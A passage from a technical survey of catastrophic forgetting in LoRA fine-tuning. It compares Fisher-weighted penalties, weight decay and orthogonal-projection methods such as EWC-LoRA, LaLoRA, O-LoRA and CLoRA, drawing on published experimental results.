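The numerator $\bar\theta$ depends only on the original matrix's singular values, and $\sigma_1(BA)$ is the largest singular value of the update. An $s^*$ below 1 means that the adapter has already crossed the threshold as trained. On 18 adapters for seven models, the formula predicted the threshold to within a factor of two for 82% of layers. Using each adapter's median threshold for all its layers is equally accurate, but finding that median requires measuring the layers first. The formula also separated layers with intruders from those without, with an average AUC of 0.89 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

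Forgetting followed the threshold closely. In a rank-256 math adapter for Mistral-7B, 91% of layers had intruders. Doubling that update raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 9.7 to 9,092 on Wikipedia. A rank-16 adapter for OLMo-2 had no intruders, and quadrupling it left perplexity at 7.5. When Xie and Alanwar compared updates of equal total size, changes to layers above the threshold caused up to 240 times as much forgetting as changes to layers below it. The strength of an update's leading direction relative to the original matrix is thus a better warning sign of forgetting than the update's rank or total size.

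Two other studies connect forgetting to the strength of the update. Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard (2024), in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics*, found signs of a similar threshold in a simplified mathematical model of attention. Wi and Park (2026), in *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?*, observed that the adapter's largest singular value grew during training while accuracy on pretraining text fell. They also offer a proof that growing singular values cause forgetting, but it guarantees very little for large networks because the guarantee is proportional to the smallest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix, which is close to zero in such networks.

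### When rank matters

The evidence on how rank affects forgetting is mixed. Biderman and colleagues saw more forgetting at higher rank after a single fine-tune. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging each adapter into the weights before starting the next, and saw the most forgetting at the lowest ranks. Adapters of every rank they tried caused more forgetting than full fine-tuning, because each task added its own intruder dimensions.

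Steele (2026), in *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, proposes that the effect of rank depends on how similar the tasks are. The gradients of each task span a subspace, and the minimum principal angle $\theta$ between two subspaces is the angle between their closest directions. It is 0° if they share a direction and 90° if they are orthogonal. Steele suggests that an adapter effectively uses about

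$$r_{eff} = \min\left(r,\ \frac{c}{1-\cos\theta}\right)$$

directions, where $c$ is a constant. Extra rank then matters only when the angle is small. The correlation between rank and forgetting was 0.68 at low angles and 0.12 at high ones.

In the tests on real data, forgetting varied modestly with rank. At ranks 4, 8 and 16, it was 8.6%, 13.5% and 12.7% on a sequence of image tasks, and 8.8%, 11.1% and 10.8% on a sequence of language tasks. Steele places the change between the two regimes at about 38°, but all the angles reported between real tasks were at least 45°. These experiments used only small models, so the claim that rank matters for similar tasks still needs a direct test on large language models.

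The angle can't yet be used to predict forgetting. Steele fits forgetting as $\alpha_f(1-\cos^2\theta)+\beta$ with a positive $\alpha_f$, so forgetting rises as the tasks move apart. But an update orthogonal to the old task's gradients leaves the old loss unchanged to a first approximation, which suggests that forgetting should fall. Methods that force updates to be orthogonal rely on this approximation. Steele's explanation is that the more distinct tasks were also easier to forget for other reasons.

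Model size can also reverse which method forgets less. In *On Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Decomposition-Based Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Ahmad, Zheng and Cao (2026) trained image classifiers on four tasks in sequence. They included LoRETTA, a tensor adapter that treats a weight matrix as an array with many dimensions and builds the update from a chain of small factors. On the smaller model, LoRA at rank 8 lost 14.9 points on old tasks, full fine-tuning lost 7.4, and LoRETTA lost 7.2 with less than a fifth of LoRA's parameters. On the larger model, LoRA lost 2.3 points, LoRETTA 3.4 and full fine-tuning 6.9. Raising LoRA's rank on the smaller model steadily reduced forgetting. The methods used different learning rates, each chosen for average accuracy over the sequence, so the adapter's shape may not explain all of these differences.

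### What the frozen weights contribute

Some of LoRA's protection may come from freezing most of the model. Pandey (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning*, trained BERT, a small text model, on four language tasks in sequence. Average forgetting was 19.9% with full fine-tuning and 0.6% with LoRA. In separate runs that froze different parts of the model, training only the top two layers still gave 14.8% forgetting, while training only the final classifier gave 3.1%, close to the 2.6% for LoRA in those runs. Training the classifier involves no low-rank update to the layers below, so the small number of trainable weights is the more likely explanation for the low forgetting.

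Pandey also measured how similar a model's internal features stayed across tasks. In GPT-2, the average internal vectors of different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.999 with the original weights frozen and 0.894 after full fine-tuning. Stable shared features would help preserve performance on old tasks, but these measurements came from different models than the main forgetting result.

The size of LoRA's advantage in this experiment is doubtful. Both methods used a learning rate of 0.00002, but Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA needs about ten times the rate of full fine-tuning. LoRA also ended with lower average accuracy across all four tasks (59.5% against 64.5%), so it may have forgotten little because it learned little. When Pandey extended the sequence to six tasks, LoRA's average forgetting was 5.6%, but its accuracy at recognizing paraphrases fell by more than 35 points.

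Reinforcement learning gives a similar contrast. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained Qwen3 models on math and found that LoRA changed the weights about one-seventh as much as full fine-tuning, relative to their original size. The fully fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, fell from 45.8% to 22.2% when the model reasoned at length before answering. A LoRA model of the same size scored 46.7%. However, both comparisons set LoRA models trained for 100 steps against a fully fine-tuned model trained for 200, and the weight comparison also uses a 32-billion-parameter LoRA model against the 14-billion-parameter fully fine-tuned one. Even full fine-tuning changed the weights by well under 1%, so a small total change can coincide with a large drop in score.

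### Settings to choose before adding a penalty

It makes sense to tune the learning rate first. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer* calls it usually the most important setting, and LoRA is more sensitive to it than full fine-tuning is. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), which trained classifiers to detect unsafe prompts, LoRA at its planned learning rate scored 3.4 points below its best, while full fine-tuning scored only 0.2 points below its best. Biderman and colleagues recommend trying rates from 0.00001 to 0.0005 and picking the highest that trains stably. That advice is meant to maximize learning, so someone who needs to keep old behavior should also test lower rates, because high ones produced more intruder dimensions and more forgetting.

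The best learning rate can change with the rank. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* derives how to adjust it, and finds that in one common setup LoRA and full fine-tuning have the same best rate. The tenfold rule is therefore only a starting point, and when ranks are compared at one fixed learning rate, the differences may come from how well that rate suits each rank.

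Training for fewer steps is often the easiest way to limit forgetting. In the math instruction runs, full fine-tuning reached its best GSM8K score after 4 epochs and rank-256 LoRA after 8, so training to 16 epochs caused more forgetting without improving the score. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that forgetting in RoBERTa kept rising after test accuracy stopped improving. Saving regular checkpoints makes it possible to return to the point where accuracy levelled off.

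Adapting fewer layers is a less promising way to limit forgetting. Most of the learning on code came from the feedforward layers, which process each token separately, and Thinking Machines reports that attention-only LoRA does worse even with the same number of trainable parameters. In Pandey's runs, adapting only the top layer caused 2.9% forgetting, no better than adapting all layers. Reducing the update's strength separately for each layer may work better. Xie and Alanwar used their thresholds to set a budget for each layer, which cut forgetting by 62% on the most fragile model without hurting performance on the new task.

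Rank should be chosen mainly to suit the new task. Biderman and colleagues suggest 256 for instruction tuning if memory allows, because models trained at ranks of 16 to 64 often learned too little code, while Thinking Machines finds that small ranks are enough for reinforcement learning. The scale $\alpha$ has to rise with the rank because $BA$ is multiplied by $\alpha/r$. At rank 256, this factor is 1/32 with $\alpha = 8$ and 2 with $\alpha = 2r = 512$. Shuttleworth and colleagues got equal new-task performance from $\alpha = 8$ and $\alpha = 2r$, but the models trained with $\alpha = 8$ had more intruder dimensions and forgot more.

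## Weight penalties on a low-rank update

If plain LoRA still forgets too much at a well-chosen learning rate, one option is to add an EWC-style penalty to the loss. Since the original weights are frozen, the penalty can act either on the update itself,

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{i,j}F_{ij}\,(BA)_{ij}^2,$$

or on the two factors separately,

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\left[\sum_{k,j} F^{A}_{kj}\,(A-A_0)_{kj}^2+\sum_{i,k} F^{B}_{ik}\,B_{ik}^2\right],$$

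where $A_0$ is the random starting value of $A$. The starting value of $B$ is zero, so it drops out.

The importance values $F$ can be computed once from the original model and then fixed, or re-estimated after each fine-tune. Zheng and colleagues compare three options: a fixed importance for every weight of the original model, separate importances for $A$ and $B$, and an importance, updated after each task, for the entries of $BA$.

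### Penalizing the factors or their product

Many different pairs of $A$ and $B$ give the same update, but a penalty on the factors can differ between them. Suppose both factors are single numbers, $a$ and $b$, so that the update is $ab$. Moving from (1, 1) to (2, 0.5) leaves the update at 1, so the model's behavior does not change. With all importances equal to 1, and leaving out $\lambda/2$, the penalty on the factors is $(2-1)^2 + (0.5-1)^2 = 1.25$. The penalty is also 1.25 for moving from (1, 1) to (2, 1.5), although this triples the update. A penalty on the product would be 0 for the move to (2, 0.5) and 4 for the move to (2, 1.5).

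The error comes from a missing term. For small moves, the product changes by about $b\,\Delta a + a\,\Delta b$, and the square of that is

$$b^2\Delta a^2 + a^2\Delta b^2 + 2ab\,\Delta a\,\Delta b.$$

Separate penalties keep the two squares and drop the last term, which is negative when the factors' changes offset each other and positive when they reinforce each other. Zheng and colleagues prove the same result for matrices. The problem is also larger for matrices, because replacing $B$ with $BM$ and $A$ with $M^{-1}A$ leaves the update unchanged for any invertible $r \times r$ matrix $M$. At rank 16, that gives 256 independent ways to change the factors without changing the model, and the factor penalty can apply to all of them.

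The effect of a step also depends on the current values of the factors. Changing $A$ by $\Delta A$ changes the update by $B\,\Delta A$, which is zero while $B$ is zero and grows as $B$ grows. *GPart* (Mandica, Brzozowski and colleagues, 2026) notes that, in LoRA generally, steps of equal size in $A$ and $B$ can change the weights by different amounts at different stages of training. A penalty that assigns $A$ a fixed importance cannot account for this change.

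### Why the starting point gives $A$ no importance

Let $G$ be the gradient of an example's log-probability with respect to the full weight matrix. By the chain rule, and leaving out LoRA's scale factor, the gradients for the two factors are

$$\nabla_B = G A^\top, \qquad \nabla_A = B^\top G.$$

At the start of training, $B$ is zero, so $\nabla_A$ is zero for every example. Fisher information is an average of squared gradients, so estimating it at this point gives every entry of $A$ an importance of zero.

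In LaLoRA, Sliwa and colleagues penalize the factors separately and make their estimate at this point. Their paper does not discuss the zero gradient. Its appendix derives what the penalty implies for the entries of $BA$, but the derivation inverts the importance of $A$, which requires that importance to be positive.

The paper's measurements show these zeros in a rank-16 adapter for Llama-3.2-3B, where 2,752,512 trainable values had an importance of 0. This is exactly the number of entries in $A$, which has 16 × 3,072 entries for each of the two adapted matrices in each of 28 layers. The other 1,835,008 values, which match the size of $B$, all had positive importance. The entries of $A$ moved slightly further during training with LaLoRA than with plain LoRA (0.0249 on average, against 0.0197). The most important tenth of all values moved less than a hundredth as far as with plain LoRA.

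Keeping $B$ small limits the update $BA$, but the limit weakens if $A$ grows. In the scalar case, suppose training starts from $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, and the full weight has importance 1. Then $b$ has importance 1 and $a$ has importance 0. Training can reach the same model, with an update of 1, through $a = 1$ and $b = 1$, for a penalty of 1, or through $a = 10$ and $b = 0.1$, for a penalty of 0.01. $A$ did not grow nearly that much in the experiment, but the penalty does not prevent it.

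A more detailed importance estimate does not solve this problem. Sliwa and colleagues also describe a version of LaLoRA that models interactions between $A$ and $B$, but every term involving $A$ contains the gradient passed back through $B$, so those terms are also zero at the start.

The simplest fix is to measure importance for the full matrix and penalize $BA$, because $G$ does not depend on how the adapter splits the update. Estimating importance after some training also gives $A$ nonzero importance values, but by then the model may already have lost some of the behavior the penalty is meant to protect.

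### EWC-LoRA step by step

EWC-LoRA, the method of Zheng and colleagues, penalizes the product. It is designed for a sequence of tasks and repeats these steps for each task $t$:

1. Start a new adapter with $B$ at zero and $A$ random.
2. Train $A$ and $B$ on the task loss plus $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{i,j} F^{cum}_{ij}(BA)_{ij}^2$, where $F^{cum}$ is the importance accumulated from earlier tasks.
3. Compute the gradient for the full weight matrix on each training example of the task, square it, and average the squares to get $F_t$.
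4. Replace $F^{cum}$ with $0.9\,F^{cum} + F_t$.
5. Add $BA$ to the frozen weights, then delete the task's data and $F_t$.

Each adapter is merged into the weights before the next task, so $BA$ is always the change from the model after the previous task. Storage doesn't grow with the number of tasks. The penalty's gradient for $A$ is $\lambda B^\top(F^{cum} \odot BA)$, where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, so the penalty restrains $A$ as soon as $B$ is nonzero.

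Zheng and colleagues compared measures of weight importance on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. They split it into ten tasks of ten categories each and trained an image model that had been pretrained on a large part of ImageNet. Final accuracy is the average over all ten tasks after training on the last one.

| Importance | Final accuracy | Stability | Plasticity | Extra memory |
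|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain LoRA) | 82.99 | 87.56 | 98.86 | 0 GB |
| Precomputed on the whole model | 83.87 | 93.15 | 94.74 | 1 GB |
| Separate for $A$ and $B$ | 86.41 | 94.23 | 96.47 | 4 GB |
| For $\Delta W = BA$ | 87.91 | 94.45 | 97.99 | 6 GB |

Estimating importance separately for $A$ and $B$ gave almost the same stability as estimating it for $BA$, but lower plasticity. That fits the scalar example, in which the penalty on the factors can increase even when the model stays the same.

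The poor result for precomputed importance is harder to interpret. Zheng and colleagues attribute it to noise from directions that belong to the frozen weights. But they prove in their appendix that the gradients for $W$ and $\Delta W$ are identical, so the precomputed estimate would match EWC-LoRA's if both used the same data and the same weights. The estimates differ because the precomputed one was made in advance on all ten tasks, including those the model had not yet learned, whereas EWC-LoRA adds each task's importance only after training on it.

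None of these scores measures what the model knew before the first task. EWC-LoRA starts with $F^{cum}$ at zero unless the user supplies a prior, so the first task trains as plain LoRA, without a penalty, and a single fine-tune gets no protection. To protect the reference model, the user would have to fill $F^{cum}$ with importance measured on examples of its old behavior, which amounts to the precomputed version. The CIFAR-100 experiment did not test how well this preserves pretrained skills.

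On sequences of tasks, EWC-LoRA clearly outperformed plain LoRA. Final accuracy rose from 83.0% to 87.9% on CIFAR-100, from 69.8% to 73.5% on DomainNet, from 64.9% to 72.9% on ImageNet-R (artistic renderings of objects), and from 40.0% to 59.9% on ImageNet-A (photographs that ordinary classifiers mislabel). The average gain is 9.1 points (the paper's text gives 8.92), and over half of the total gain comes from ImageNet-A. On ImageNet-R, a method that adds modules for each task reached 78.7%, well above EWC-LoRA.

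The language experiments used four text-classification datasets in three different orders. The main comparison was with O-LoRA, which pushes the updates for different tasks to be orthogonal. With T5-large, EWC-LoRA averaged 76.39% and O-LoRA 75.01%, though O-LoRA was ahead by 0.1 points in one order. With Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, EWC-LoRA averaged 63.08% and O-LoRA 60.01%. The results do not include plain LoRA, so they do not show how much forgetting the penalty prevented. They also measure only how well the model retains earlier classification tasks, and a model could do well on those while losing its ability to follow instructions.

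### LaLoRA and the plain L2 anchor

LaLoRA addresses the single fine-tune. Sliwa and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K for 15 epochs, with adapters on the query and key matrices of the attention layers. They measured old skills by average accuracy on WinoGrande, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, three multiple-choice tests of common sense and science. They compared the Fisher penalty with an L2 anchor, which pulls every entry of $A$ and $B$ back to its starting value with equal strength. For each method, they used validation data to pick one setting that favored old skills and one that favored the new task. The table gives averages over three runs.

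| Method | Old skills | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 60.9 | 24.8 |
| LaLoRA, favoring old skills | 64.9 | 24.0 |
| LaLoRA, favoring the new task | 63.5 | 25.3 |
| L2 anchor, favoring old skills | 65.7 | 18.4 |
| L2 anchor, favoring the new task | 63.3 | 24.8 |

LaLoRA preserved 4 points of accuracy on old skills and lowered GSM8K accuracy by 0.8 points, a drop within the variation between runs. The L2 anchor preserved slightly more but lowered GSM8K accuracy by over 6 points. The paper's text gives 65.9% as LaLoRA's best old-skill score, but that comes from a much stronger penalty, which lowered GSM8K accuracy to 22.3%.

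The full sweep is a fairer comparison because it includes settings where the two methods preserve old skills equally well. With weak penalties, both scored 26.2% on GSM8K and had nearly equal old-skill scores (62.7% for LaLoRA and 62.4% for the anchor). When both had an old-skill score of 65.7%, LaLoRA scored 24.9% on GSM8K and the anchor scored 18.4%. The Fisher values therefore seem to matter mainly when the penalty is strong.

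However, the L2 anchor also penalizes changes to $A$, while LaLoRA does not, because the importance of $A$ is zero. Some of LaLoRA's better learning may come from leaving $A$ unpenalized and not from weighting the entries of $B$ by importance. Testing an L2 anchor on $B$ alone would help separate the two explanations.

The advantage also varied with the model and the new task. When Sliwa and colleagues trained the same model on MATH, a set of competition problems, an L2 anchor scored 65.7% on old skills and 7.6% on MATH. LaLoRA at $\lambda = 10^3$ scored slightly lower on both, at 64.9% and 7.0%. Weakening the LaLoRA penalty raised the MATH score to 9.9% but lowered the old-skills score to 63.2%. On GSM8K with Llama-3.1-8B, LaLoRA scored 70.6% on old skills and 40.9% on the new task, compared with 61.6% and 34.9% for plain LoRA. The best L2 setting reached 70.0% and 37.6%.

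Plain LoRA's accuracy on the new task peaked around epoch 7 in the run with the larger model, so some of the final difference comes from training for too long. A comparison with LoRA stopped at its best checkpoint would show how much the penalty adds beyond early stopping. A more basic limitation of all these results is that Sliwa and colleagues estimated importance on the same three datasets they used to measure forgetting.

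### What weight decay does to a LoRA update

Ordinary weight decay is easy to mistake for a penalty on the size of the update. When applied to an adapter, it shrinks $A$ and $B$ toward zero. This does put a ceiling on the update, because

$$\|BA\|_F \le \|B\|_F\,\|A\|_F \le \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|A\|_F^2+\|B\|_F^2\right).$$

The first inequality is a standard property of the Frobenius norm, and the second holds because $xy \le (x^2+y^2)/2$ for any two numbers. If the decay term on the right is small, the update must be small too.

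A small update can still have a large right-hand side. With scalar factors (10, 0.1), the right-hand side is about 50 and the update is 1. With (10, 0), it is 50 and the update is zero. Similarly, a new adapter already has a penalty on $A$, although the model is still identical to the reference. Some of the effect of decay is therefore to shrink the random values in $A$, and decay also favors factors of equal size whether or not that helps preserve anything. An L2 anchor avoids the initial penalty because it pulls $A$ toward $A_0$ instead of zero, but it can still penalize changes that leave $BA$ the same.

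To limit the size of the update itself, one can penalize $\|BA\|_F^2$. This does not require building the full matrix, since

$$\|BA\|_F^2 = \mathrm{tr}\left[(B^\top B)(AA^\top)\right],$$

and both matrices in parentheses are only $r \times r$. This penalty treats all weights as equally important, which may not be good enough. When Zheng and colleagues tried uniform importance on CIFAR-100, stability rose from 87.6% to 92.3%, but plasticity fell from 98.9% to 94.6%. Final accuracy was 83.02%, almost exactly the same as with no penalty.

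### Choosing the strength of the penalty

A sweep on GPT-2 Large shows the trade-off that $\lambda$ controls. In *Multiplicative Modulation for Adaptation*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a rank-8 adapter on eight text domains in sequence. After each domain, they estimated importance for the adapter's factors from 64 training sequences. They call this EWC-LoRA, but it penalizes $A$ and $B$ separately, unlike Zheng and colleagues' method of the same name. The table gives the change in perplexity from the original model, so negative numbers are improvements. The middle column shows the change on each domain just after training on it, and the last column shows the change on the seven earlier domains at the end of the sequence.

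| $\lambda$ | Newly trained domain | Earlier domains at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain LoRA) | −24.3% | +11.7% |
| $10^3$ | −24.1% | +3.3% |
| $10^4$ | −21.5% | −5.3% |
| $10^5$ | −14.7% | −11.7% |

At $\lambda = 10^3$, the penalty removed most of the damage to earlier domains with almost no reduction in learning. At $\lambda = 10^5$, the model learned much less, though it kept most of what it did learn. Mixing in 16 stored sequences from each earlier domain worked better than either of the two stronger penalties, with −22.4% on new domains and −13.7% on earlier ones. EWC's advantage over replay is that it does not require storing the old text.

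A good value of $\lambda$ from one experiment says little about another, because the scale of the Fisher values depends on how one computes them. In Zheng and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiment, the best $\lambda$ was $10^7$ with one estimator and $10^5$ with another. Several implementation details also change the scale:

- Summing squared gradients over examples gives larger values than averaging them.
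- Squaring the average gradient of a batch gives smaller values than averaging the squared gradients of its examples. If the gradients of $n$ examples are unrelated and average out to zero, the difference is about a factor of $n$.
- LoRA adds $\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ to the weights. If the penalty uses only $BA$, then doubling $\alpha$ doubles the real update for the same factors without changing the penalty.

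One way to find a starting value for $\lambda$ is to train plain LoRA once and compute $R = \frac{1}{2}\sum F_{ij}(\Delta W)_{ij}^2$ for the finished update. If the training loss fell by 0.5 and $R$ is $5 \times 10^{-6}$, then $\lambda = 0.5/(5 \times 10^{-6}) = 10^5$ makes the penalty on that update equal to the drop in loss. A reasonable first sweep runs from a hundredth of this value to ten times it, in factors of ten.

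Tuning $\lambda$ in small steps is rarely worthwhile. In LaLoRA's GSM8K runs, raising $\lambda$ from $10^3$ to $10^6$ increased old-skill accuracy by only one point, from 64.9% to 65.9%. Accuracy on GSM8K moved between 22.3% and 25.8% without a steady trend, and results for a single setting varied by up to 1.7 points between runs. It makes more sense to repeat two or three promising values with different random seeds, then choose the one that gives the highest new-task accuracy within the limit set on forgetting.

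### Data and cost of the Fisher estimate

The importance estimate can work with little data. By default, Sliwa and colleagues used one batch of four examples from each of their three datasets. Two batches gave a slightly better trade-off, and using all the data improved learning but prevented about the same amount of forgetting. Estimating importance on WinoGrande or ARC alone reduced forgetting on all three tests, but using all three datasets worked best.

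These tests are similar to one another, though, so a dozen common-sense questions may not protect a refusal or an output format. The surrogate data should include examples of every behavior to be preserved. For refusals, one can compute the gradients on the reference model's own answers to harmful prompts. The average importance for each kind of example is also worth checking, because LaLoRA adds up the values from its datasets, and a dataset with much larger gradients can dominate the total.

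Using the model's own answers also matches the definition of Fisher information, which averages over outputs drawn from the model. Many implementations use the dataset's labels instead, which gives the "empirical Fisher". On CIFAR-100, Zheng and colleagues reached final accuracies of 87.91% with dataset labels, 88.10% with labels sampled from the model, and 88.32% with an exact average over all the categories. An exact average from only 500 images was nearly as good, at 88.28%. A language model has too many possible answers for an exact average, so sampling is the practical choice.

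Storage depends on whether the penalty acts on the factors or on the product. For one 4096 × 4096 matrix at rank 16, the importance values take about 0.5 megabytes in 32-bit numbers for the factors and 67 megabytes for the product. LaLoRA's estimate took less than a second per dataset, and its penalty added 40 megabytes of memory and 0.006 seconds per training step. EWC-LoRA hardly slowed training on images, but it needed 6 extra gigabytes for a model with only about 86 million weights. For a large language model with adapters on every layer, a penalty on the product would need tens of gigabytes for the importance values alone.

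Computing importance for a whole language model can also be slow. In *How to Alleviate Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs Finetuning?*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2025) report that an earlier combination of EWC and LoRA needed 22 hours on an A800 GPU and 23 gigabytes of storage for the six-billion-parameter GPT-J. Their alternative is about 20 times faster and needs 10–15% of the storage. They first train an adapter on general text. To estimate the importance of each entry of $BA$, they multiply its movement at each training step by a gradient, add up the products, and divide by the square of the entry's total movement.

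This score is meant to measure how much each entry helped reduce the loss on general text. But Song and colleagues infer the gradient from the movement of $BA$ itself, so the sum is a total of squared movements. An entry can therefore score highly just by moving back and forth, even if it barely affected the loss. The penalty also holds the model close to its state after the extra training on general text, and that state may already differ from the reference model.

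Sliwa and colleagues suggest that developers publish importance values along with a model's weights. Users could then protect the model without needing its training data, but they would still have to check that the published values cover the behaviors they care about.

### Signs that the penalty is failing

A penalty that is too strong is the easiest failure to notice, because accuracy on the new task levels off well below that of plain LoRA, as it did with the L2 anchor on GSM8K. Before lowering $\lambda$, it helps to check whether the penalty acts on the LoRA factors, because it may be penalizing changes that do not affect the model.

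A penalty can also protect the wrong things. If scores on the surrogate data hold steady while other old skills decline, that data is probably too narrow. Behavior that the model is very confident about, such as a near-certain refusal, can suffer even when the data includes it. EWC approximates a KL penalty near the reference model, where confident outputs have very small gradients, so it may give them almost no protection.

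Logging the penalty and the sizes of $A$, $B$ and $BA$ during training helps to tell these problems apart. If $A$ and the update keep growing while the penalty barely rises, the importance of $A$ may be zero. If the penalty on $BA$ stays small while old behavior disappears, the importance estimate may have missed the weights that matter, or the model may have moved so far from its starting point that an estimate made there is no longer accurate. Raising $\lambda$ can help when the model has moved too far, but it cannot protect a weight whose importance is zero.

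The importance values also go out of date with repeated fine-tuning. Zheng and colleagues recomputed them for old tasks as training continued and found that their pattern gradually drifted, although the ranking of the weights changed less. Keeping examples of old behavior makes it possible to recompute the values before each new fine-tune. If the old behavior still disappears at the largest $\lambda$ that allows acceptable learning, the next step is to try a different kind of constraint.

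## Keeping updates out of protected directions

A weight penalty makes some changes expensive. A projection makes them impossible: the update can grow as large as the new task requires, but it has no effect on the inputs behind the old behavior. For one weight matrix, the condition is

$$\Delta W x = 0 \quad \text{for every protected input } x.$$

Here $x$ is the layer's input vector for one token. If the condition holds for every token of a protected text in every adapted layer, the model's output on that text cannot change. The first adapted layer produces the same output as before, so the next one receives the same input as before, and this continues through to the final probabilities. Unlike EWC's approximation, this guarantee holds for an update of any size.

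### A two-dimensional example

Suppose the protected input is $q = (0.6, 0.8)$ and the new task needs a different output for $x = (1, 0)$. A rank-1 update $\sigma\,uv^\top$ shifts the output along $u$ by $\sigma$ times the dot product of $v$ and the input. Ordinary training might learn $v = (1, 0)$. Since $v^\top q = 0.6$ and $v^\top x = 1$, the output for $q$ would then shift 60% as much as the output for $x$.

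To prevent this, subtract from $v$ its component along $q$:

$$v' = v - (v^\top q)\,q = (1, 0) - 0.6\,(0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, -0.48).$$

Now $v'^\top q = 0$, so the protected input gets no shift. The new input still gets 64% of the original shift, and raising $\sigma$ by a factor of 1.56 restores the full shift. Much less survives when the two inputs are similar. For a new input of $(0.8, 0.6)$, only about 8% of the shift remains, and $\sigma$ has to grow about thirteenfold to restore it. If the new input points in the same direction as $q$, no allowed update can change its output. Protecting a second, independent direction in this two-dimensional space would rule out every update.

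For a real layer, let the columns of $Q$ be $k$ protected directions of length 1, all orthogonal to each other. The projector $P = I - QQ^\top$ removes an input's components along these directions, so $\Delta W = BAP$ maps every input in their span to zero. After training, replacing $A$ with $AP$ gives an ordinary LoRA adapter.

Several methods put a projector on the output side, as in $\Delta W = (I - UU^\top)BA$. The update then cannot change the layer's output along the columns of $U$, but $\Delta W x$ can still be nonzero for a protected input $x$. An input-side projector instead restricts which inputs the update affects.

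### Directions from earlier adapters

O-LoRA is an output-side method for sequences of tasks. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning*, train a new adapter for each task, freeze the earlier ones, and add this term to the loss for task $t$:

$$\lambda \sum_{i<t} \|B_i^\top B_t\|_F^2.$$

It is zero when every column of the new $B$ is orthogonal to every column of the old $B$ matrices. The idea is that an old adapter approximately records its task's gradients. There is good reason to expect this for $B$, because it starts at zero and each step of plain gradient descent adds a multiple of $GA^\top$, so its columns are combinations of the columns of past gradients. Even then, orthogonality to those gradients protects the old loss only to a first approximation.

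On a benchmark of text-classification tasks, a T5-large model trained on the tasks in sequence with a single LoRA adapter reached an average accuracy of 43.7%. O-LoRA reached 75.8%, and training on all tasks together reached 80.0%. Much of O-LoRA's improvement came from using separate adapters, which reached 66.4% without the orthogonality term. The term mattered more in LLaMA-7B, where accuracy was 33.1% with separate adapters alone and 76.8% with O-LoRA. O-LoRA also preserved more of LLaMA-7B's general knowledge. The model's MMLU score fell from 37.5% before fine-tuning to 33.6% with O-LoRA, 28.6% with separate adapters alone and 23.3% with a single adapter, which is about chance level.

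Each task also uses up some of the available directions. At rank 16, it takes 16 of the 4,096 output directions in a 4096 × 4096 matrix, whether or not it needs them all. Wan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Adaptive Adapter Tuning in Orthogonal Subspaces for Continual Learning in LLMs*, let training choose the number. Their OA-Adapter is a small linear module instead of a LoRA update. It multiplies each internal dimension by

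$$\gamma_i = \mathrm{sign}(g_i)\,\max(|g_i| - \tau,\, 0),$$

where $g_i$ and the threshold $\tau$ are both trainable. Any dimension with $|g_i|$ below the threshold switches off, and later tasks only have to avoid the dimensions that remained on. On the same benchmark, OA-Adapter scored 76.0% against 75.3% for O-LoRA, with 58.5% fewer parameters. The saving in parameters is more impressive than the small gain in accuracy.

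Neither method helps when you fine-tune a downloaded model only once, because there is no earlier adapter to avoid. In that case, the protected directions have to come from the model's weights or activations.

### Directions from the pretrained weights

A singular value decomposition of $W_0$ orders its directions by strength. MiLoRA (2024) initializes the adapter from the weakest components, in the hope that training won't change the strong ones. But it sets only the starting point and doesn't constrain later updates.

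Lu, Qian and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Low-Rank Adaptation with Subspace Regularization for Continued Training*, add a constraint during training. Their method, CLoRA, penalizes

$$\|B^\top P_{out}\|_F^2 + \|A P_{in}\|_F^2,$$

where $P_{out}$ and $P_{in}$ each contain $k$ fixed directions. By default these directions are random. In a separate comparison, Lu and colleagues took them from the strongest or weakest singular vectors of $W_0$. They trained Llama-2-7B on common-sense questions and measured forgetting on two sets of harder questions from other fields.

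| Method | New task | BIG-Bench Hard | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 34.9 | 18.6 |
| LoRA | 79.9 | 26.7 | 14.5 |
| MiLoRA | 80.0 | 25.1 | 17.7 |
| LoRA with an L2 penalty | 80.8 | 32.9 | 16.6 |
| CLoRA, 128 random directions | 80.7 | 30.8 | 12.1 |
| CLoRA, 2,048 random directions | 83.7 | 38.7 | 20.6 |
| CLoRA, 2,048 strongest directions | 83.6 | 38.8 | 20.1 |
| CLoRA, 2,048 weakest directions | 83.0 | 41.0 | 20.4 |

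CLoRA works well here, but probably not because it protects the right directions, since random, strong and weak directions gave similar results. A random half of a layer's input space contains about half of the squared length of any typical input, old or new, so protecting random directions can't favor old behavior. It does make the whole update smaller. With 2,048 random directions, the update's largest singular value was 4.5 times smaller than with plain LoRA, and its effect on the layer's output was 5.6 times smaller. Most of the protection could therefore come from the smaller update. CLoRA also learned the new task better than plain LoRA, which suggests that training plain LoRA for three epochs at a learning rate of 0.0003 was too aggressive. Comparing CLoRA with LoRA at lower learning rates would help to show how much of CLoRA's advantage comes from the smaller update.

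### Directions from activations

The most direct way to find the protected directions is to run examples of the old behavior through the model and record the vectors that enter or leave each layer.

Luo, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *SC-LoRA*, record layer outputs on 256 examples of the new task and 256 examples of the behavior to be kept. They compute a covariance matrix for each set, $C_{new}$ and $C_{old}$, and take the top $r$ eigenvectors of

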